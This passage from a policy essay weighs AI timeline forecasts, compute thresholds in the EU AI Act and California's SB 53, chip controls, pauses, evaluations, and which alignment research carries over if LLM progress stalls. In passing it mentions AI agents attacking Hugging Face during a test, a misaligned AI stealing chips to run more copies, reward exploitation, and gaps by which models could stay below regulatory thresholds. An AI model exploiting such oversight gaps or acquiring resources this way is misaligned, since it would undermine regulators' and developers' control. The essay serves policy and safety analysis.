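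Dividing the second answer by the first gives a conditional risk of about 0.5% for the superforecasters and 3% to 4% for the experts. This estimate is crude because the two medians needn't come from the same person. The groups nearly agreed on whether AGI would arrive this century but differed about sevenfold on how dangerous it would be. More evidence about scaling could have brought their dates closer together without much reducing their disagreement about the danger. The experts' 3% is not directly comparable with the 5% in the AI Impacts surveys, which counted disempowerment as well as extinction.

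### How long a long timeline is

The timelines to advanced AI that people call "long" have become much shorter. Toner (2025), a former member of OpenAI's board, describes the change in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*. Before ChatGPT, people with "short" timelines argued that very advanced AI might arrive within 10 or 20 years, so preparation should start at once. People with "long" timelines replied that there was no sign it would arrive in the next 30 years, so preparing would be a waste of time. Toner considers that debate perfectly sensible. In 2016, one writer took 8,500 words to justify giving advanced AI more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036.

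In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord retells Toner's argument that many people who now count as having long timelines expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years. His example is Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, whose median date for the full automation of remote work is 2045. By the standards of the old debate, this is a short timeline and a reason to prepare.

One objection to the argument is that long timelines have become short only among people in tech. A reader raised it on the Effective Altruism Forum in reply to *First post of @Helen Toner (of OpenAI board crisis fame)'s new Substack*, which reproduces the start of the essay. The reader said that when somebody recently asked a room of computational physicists whether AI could soon replace them, they laughed and said "not in our lifetimes". The reader allowed that the physicists might not know the latest AI, but thought people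 in tech might not know the latest physics either.

The more important objection here comes from a commenter on *Foom & Doom 1*, who argues that "the success of LLMs is the only reason people have super short timelines". If LLMs stalled, forecasters might reasonably move back towards their earlier dates, and Toner's comparison would be somewhat weaker. They shouldn't go all the way back, because the data centres, the money and the much larger number of researchers would still exist. Many forecasters also thought AGI had a serious chance of arriving this century even before LLMs succeeded.

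Ord thinks it is a mistake to argue over short versus long timelines, because well-informed people disagree so much that nobody should be confident in a narrow range of years. Most of the experts give wide ranges themselves. Ord forecasts when AI will be able to take over the world if misaligned and will double the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date is 2038, but his 80% interval runs from three to a hundred years away.

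With a constant conditional risk of 10%, Ord's forecast gives the following:

| Period | Chance that such AI arrives | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Next 5 years | 20% | 2% |
| By 2038 | 50% | 5% |
| Next 100 years | 90% | 9% |

So less than a quarter of the century's risk falls in the next five years. The risk in those years is fairly small, and a stall would make it smaller, but a person who considers only those years will miss most of the total.

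A single date leaves out the uncertainty in a forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo, whom people associate with the year 2027, currently thinks 2028 is the most likely year for AI to match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. But he gives only a 27% chance of this happening by then, and a 10% chance of it taking more than 25 years. If 2028 passed without such AI, that would be consistent with his forecast. Ord worries that the public would still treat the warnings as discredited, and that the people who gave them would lose influence just when more time had become available.

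He also warns governments against choosing whichever plausible date suits them. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't plan as if it won't erupt, even though experts agree it probably won't.

### Whether anyone can prepare for an unknown technology

Some critics accept that AGI may come eventually and may be dangerous, but think nobody can usefully prepare for a technology without knowing its design or when it will arrive. They would rather work on existing harms. Toner lists bias, surveillance and poor working conditions as the problems that people with long timelines used to put first. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru questioned in 2023 how much serious attention existential worries deserve.

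The critics have a good point about design. Byrnes himself observed in 2023 that much discussion of alignment concerned the peculiarities of pure LLMs, and he doubted that this discussion would stay central even for systems that contain an LLM as one part. The critics believe that the conditional risk in the formula starts to fall only when people know what they are building. If so, work done in 2026 would do little to make an AGI built in 2056 safer.

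Ord replies that if people wait for the uncertainty to clear, the events will already have begun, and only blunt and hurried responses will be left. This argument is convincing if the next paradigm goes from its first impressive results to superintelligence in months, as Byrnes expects. If the transition takes ten years, people could do much of the work after they had seen the design. The case for waiting therefore depends on takeoff being gradual as well as late.

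Some preparation also takes years, whatever design AGI turns out to have. When Ord first met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found the field of "AI governance", and Ord didn't know what the term meant. Dafoe could begin without knowing how a model like GPT-6 Astra would work. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments compete to hire them.

Sarma and colleagues compare AGI to the contingencies that defence planners study. Planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. The comparison only partly answers the critics, because planners know the geography of Taiwan and the armies involved, while nobody knows what a successor to LLMs will look like. Sarma and colleagues make a better point, that a decision-maker learns very little from a probability alone and needs to know how far a particular action would change it.

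For example, suppose a research programme has a one-in-twenty chance of being relevant to a successor, and would lower its conditional risk from 10% to 8% if it were. With a 60% chance that the successor arrives by 2060, the programme lowers the total risk by

$$0.6 \times 0.05 \times 2\% = 0.06\%$$

If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive today, this is worth about 4.8 million lives on average, which would justify a large budget. A critic can fairly object that the one in twenty is a guess, and that with one in a million the same calculation gives fewer than a hundred lives. Carlsmith answers this kind of doubt by saying that anything we do is a bet on the future, including ignoring the risk. But that doesn't show that any particular programme is a good bet. To show that, its supporters have to explain why the work would still apply to a system that nobody has designed.

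## Which safety measures depend on continued scaling

Many safety measures that governments have adopted or debated target things LLMs need in huge amounts, such as computation and chips. If LLMs stalled, some of these measures would do much less good, so people who agree about the danger of AGI can still disagree about what to do.

| Measure | What it acts on | AGI from a cheap successor | AGI from more efficient LLMs | No AGI |
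|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds in law | Size of a training run | Miss it | Miss more models each year | Cover the largest models only |
| Chip export controls, data-centre monitoring | Access to many chips | Little use once the method is known | Cause a delay that shrinks as efficiency grows | Slow the spread of strong models |
| Pause on giant training runs | The largest runs | Little use, and may backfire | Partly effective | Holds back hacking and similar skills |
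| Evaluations before release | What a model can do | Useful if they happen in time | Useful | Useful |

### How the law counts computation

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, regulators presume that a model poses this risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The company must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The company can also contest the label by arguing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

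The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, sets a threshold ten times higher, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Its developer must report critical safety incidents and publish basic facts about the model. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage. GPT-4, at about $2\times10^{25}$ operations, would exceed only the EU's threshold, while Grok 4 would exceed both.

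Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) give two ways to count. A company can use the $6ND$ rule, or it can start from its hardware:

$$C = N \times L \times H \times U$$

$N$ is the number of chips, $L$ is how many seconds they run, $H$ is the peak speed of one chip in operations per second, and $U$ is the average share of that speed the chips reach. At half their peak speed, 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips pass $10^{25}$ operations in 23 days and $10^{26}$ in under eight months. The company's estimate may be off by up to 30%.

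The EU's total for training computation includes pretraining, fine-tuning and generating private training data, even data the company discards. A company need not count exploratory research, failed experiments, or the training of a larger model that it distils into a smaller one. If a company distilled a model trained on $10^{26}$ operations with the same proportional reduction in computation as DistilBERT, training the smaller model would take only $3\times10^{24}$ operations, plus those needed to generate its data, and it could stay below the EU's threshold.

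### Why the thresholds are already weakening

Both laws count the compute used for reinforcement learning, but a small amount can make a model much more capable. If a model trained with $9\times10^{24}$ operations received the same share of reinforcement learning as one version of DeepSeek's R1, its total would rise to only $9.3\times10^{24}$, below the EU's threshold, but it would become much better at mathematics. People who further train another company's model usually don't take on a provider's duties, because according to the European Commission they do so only if they use more than a third of the original training compute.

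Neither threshold includes the computation a model uses to answer users, so a company can make a model more capable by letting it reason for longer without bringing it closer to either threshold.

Better algorithms are a larger problem. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, dates the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ operations to 2023. If algorithmic efficiency has tripled every year since, a company could match a $10^{25}$ model of 2023 with about $4\times10^{23}$ operations in 2026. Growing budgets also push more ordinary models past the threshold, and Bertuzzi reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Regulators should therefore raise the threshold if they want to single out the leading models, or lower it if they want to catch every model as capable as the best of 2023.

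The Commission must amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make this necessary, but in April it had not committed to doing so. California's definitions are due for annual updates, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

No training-compute threshold would work well for the successor Byrnes expects. His estimate for its training comes to roughly $2\times10^{22}$ operations, which is 1/500 of the EU's threshold and 1/5,000 of California's. A threshold that low would include all eight of the small models (0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters) that the European Commission uses as examples in its guidelines, so regulators couldn't tell from the computation alone which system was dangerous.

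The European Commission can also designate a model because of its capabilities or impact, however little computation it took to train, using criteria in *Annex XIII* of the Act. This part of the law depends least on scaling, and it would work for any kind of AGI that regulators heard about in time. But *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) cites an internal document in which the Commission gave the designation criteria a lower priority for 2026.

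California defines a frontier model by the amount of computation used to train it. The Legislature acknowledged in the bill that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risk in the future and might require another law. The law's revenue test leaves another gap, because a start-up could spend billions of dollars of investors' money on a new kind of AI without selling anything.

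### Chips and data centres

Export controls limit which countries can buy advanced chips. Data-centre monitoring would let governments see who is using large numbers of chips, and perhaps for what. Both are most useful if AGI requires an enormous training run. A run as large as Grok 4's would need about 130,000 H100s for three months at half speed, which is hard to hide. Byrnes, however, expects researchers to train a superintelligence with about ten H100s.

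*Foom & Doom 1* says that knowing where the giant data centres are and what code they run would be "only marginally helpful", because tens of thousands of groups could train the new kind of system elsewhere. Monitoring would help more if the first versions were inefficient. If one took a thousand times as much computation as the essay predicts, its developers would need 10,000 H100s for about seven weeks. Governments could watch those first projects, but not later ones that needed less computation.

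Chips also matter after training, because running more copies of a system requires them. Byrnes thinks the world will already have enough chips for hundreds of millions of human-level AGIs, and that an AI that stole some would become better at stealing more. In that case, keeping a register of data centres might help less than protecting them from intruders.

If AGI instead comes from more efficient LLMs, controls on chips only delay the countries they restrict. A country limited to a tenth of the leaders' computation could match their present models in about two years if efficiency tripled every year, or in one year if it rose tenfold. The country would then have caught up if the leaders' models had stopped improving.

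### Pauses and algorithms

In 2023, the Future of Life Institute campaigned for a pause on giant AI experiments. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, Byrnes wrote that a pause on unprecedentedly large training runs would probably be good if LLMs led to transformative AI, might be good if something that resembled or contained an LLM did, and would probably be counterproductive if a quite different algorithm did. He guessed that developers trade off scaling against work on algorithms, and that limiting scaling would therefore speed up that work.

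The natural reply to Byrnes is that research on algorithms needs experiments, which need chips. Whether this reply works depends partly on what the pause limits. Final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. If a pause stopped only those runs and OpenAI moved their computing to experiments, it would have 11% more for experiments. Under the formula $R=\sqrt{LE}$, where $L$ is researchers' thinking and $E$ is experimental computing, research effort would rise by 5%. If the number of people looking for new algorithms also grew by half, it would rise by 29%. The pause would then increase algorithm research mainly because people moved into it, rather than because it freed chips.

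A limit on the total number of chips would slow research. Halving the computing power available for experiments would reduce research effort by 29% under the same formula, and by a third under the formula in which thinking is a poorer substitute for experiments.

These formulas describe research at LLM companies, where some improvements show up only in large runs. Byrnes is worried about researchers who test new ideas on toy models, who could continue under almost any limit. The reply is therefore good if AGI comes from better LLMs, but much weaker if it comes from the successor Byrnes has in mind.

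If LLMs stall without a pause, companies will probably move people and chips to other approaches anyway. A ban on giant training runs would then have little effect, good or bad, because few companies would still want to attempt them.

Byrnes would rather slow down research on algorithms directly. He asks AI researchers not to publish ideas that could lead to transformative AI, and asks their managers not to base pay and promotion on publications. He points out that companies in other industries, such as SpaceX, publish far less. He expects these measures to gain only a little time. He thinks government regulation of people who experiment with toy models is too unlikely to be worth discussing.

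Byrnes also thinks campaigns against LLMs can help researchers who are trying to replace them. These researchers can tell the campaigners that they dislike LLMs too, and present their own systems as more controllable or robust. Byrnes believes most of these researchers are sincere but considers their work the most dangerous kind of AI research.

### Testing what a system can do

Testing a system's abilities doesn't depend on how it was built. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the European Commission has been able since August 2026 to evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine their makers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. California requires large developers to publish summaries of their own risk assessments and to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Even if AI never becomes general,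 governments will still need such tests to find out how well a model can hack or help with biology.

A test just before release may be too late. Sarma and colleagues argue that a model able to help design dangerous pathogens is a concern as soon as it exists, even before it goes on sale. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Byrnes expects the successor to become superintelligent while its developers are still experimenting with it. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use only for research or prototyping before putting them on the market. California does better by requiring large developers to send the state a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. Even those reports would be slow if a complete training run takes a couple of weeks, as Byrnes expects.

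Continual learning would cause a different problem for evaluators. Today they test the same LLM that customers will use, but Byrnes points out that a system that keeps learning might fail to understand something during the test and work it out later. Evaluators would have to test such a system repeatedly, and perhaps each customer's copy separately.

### The calls of 2026 to slow down

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (ANI, September 2026) lists its three steps: outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. Amodei also wants an antitrust waiver so that companies can coordinate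 on safety, according to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Ana Maria Constantin, 2026). Constantin points out that Europe had already made much of his proposal law in August 2025.

If progress in LLMs stalled, evaluators embedded in AI companies could be more useful than any compute threshold. They might notice a company's researchers turning to a new kind of system long before the public did, if they had access to research as well as finished models. But they would learn nothing about a start-up or university that had no evaluators.

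Coordination on the pace of development would suffer more. An agreement to limit the size of training runs would restrain nobody once larger runs had stopped improving the systems. An agreement to stop and test whenever a system reached certain abilities would still apply, but only to the companies that signed it, and if a successor needed ten chips, most of the people able to build it would not have signed. Global cooperation has a similar weakness, because governments can check a promise about giant data centres much more easily than one about small experiments.

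A stall would also weaken support for slowing AI development, because many people would conclude that AI had slowed by itself. This might happen during the years when researchers were closest to finding a successor to large language models. Evaluators with a permanent role could keep working through such a period, but a temporary pause might expire before it was needed.

### Which alignment research carries over

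Some alignment research depends on features specific to LLMs, while other work would apply to almost any capable agent. The table is a rough guide, since nobody has built most of these systems.

| Research | LLMs | Successor made of deep networks | Brain-like successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring written reasoning | Useful while people can read it | Useful only if the system reasons in words | Probably no use |
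| Training on human ratings | Useful | Uncertain | Greenblatt expects it to carry over, Byrnes doubts it |
| Examining a network's internals | Useful | Probably useful with changes | Uncertain |
| Designing rewards that an agent can't exploit | More useful as reinforcement learning grows | Useful | Essential |
| Containing agents and monitoring their actions | Useful | Useful | Useful, at least during early experiments |
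| Understanding human social instincts | Little use | Some use | Essential for Byrnes's approach |

Byrnes thinks even some systems built around LLMs will require the older research on why agents would seek power and how their goals could go wrong in new situations. That research is more likely to be useful than studies of how a pure text predictor behaves.

Sarma and colleagues recommend investments that would be useful whether transformative AI arrived in 2030, in 2050 or through a fundamentally different paradigm. For governments, these include technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways to track their progress and forums for international coordination. They also suggest signs that should make people reconsider long timelines, such as AI completing several-week software projects by itself. If LLM progress stalled, such signs might not appear while a successor was still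 too weak to attract attention.

Their report also sets out what different views of scaling imply for policy. For someone who thinks deep learning will hit fundamental limits, it lists avoiding overpreparation and investing in diverse approaches to AI. Byrnes is just as doubtful about LLMs, but public funding for other approaches could speed up development of the technology he fears most.

### How a funder could divide the money

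A funder who doesn't know the route can start from the made-up numbers used earlier for the risk by 2060. LLMs accounted for 5 percentage points of risk and a successor for 3. Suppose that research has diminishing returns, so that four times the money removes twice as much risk. If a share $x$ of the money goes to work that helps only with LLMs and the rest to work that helps only with the successor, the best split makes

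$$5\sqrt{x} + 3\sqrt{1-x}$$

as large as possible. That happens when the two amounts are in the ratio $5^2$ to $3^2$, which gives 74% to LLMs and 26% to the successor. If the successor were twice as dangerous, LLMs would get 41% and the successor 59%.

Each funder also has to consider what others already pay for. Byrnes estimates that over 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance see LLMs as on a smooth path to superintelligence. If money were split 95 to 5, an extra dollar for work on the successor would remove about 2.6 times as much risk as an extra dollar for work on LLMs. The dollar would still be better spent on the successor unless not knowing its design made that work less than 38% as effective. The real advantage is probably smaller, because Byrnes is guessing about people's beliefs and not their budgets, and some work on LLMs also applies to the successor.

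Research that helps on both routes addresses all 8 points of risk. For the same spending, it is a better choice than work that helps only with LLMs, as long as it is more than five eighths as effective per point of risk.

Research specific to LLM-based AGI is urgent because that kind of AGI would probably come first, but Byrnes thinks research on its successor is urgent too. He expects that by the time the new systems could help with alignment, inventing superintelligence would be much easier for them. He recommends studying the brain now, since it already exists. Funders of such work will have to decide how much of it to publish, because an explanation of how the brain's rewards produce kindness could also help someone build a brain-like AGI that lacks kindness.
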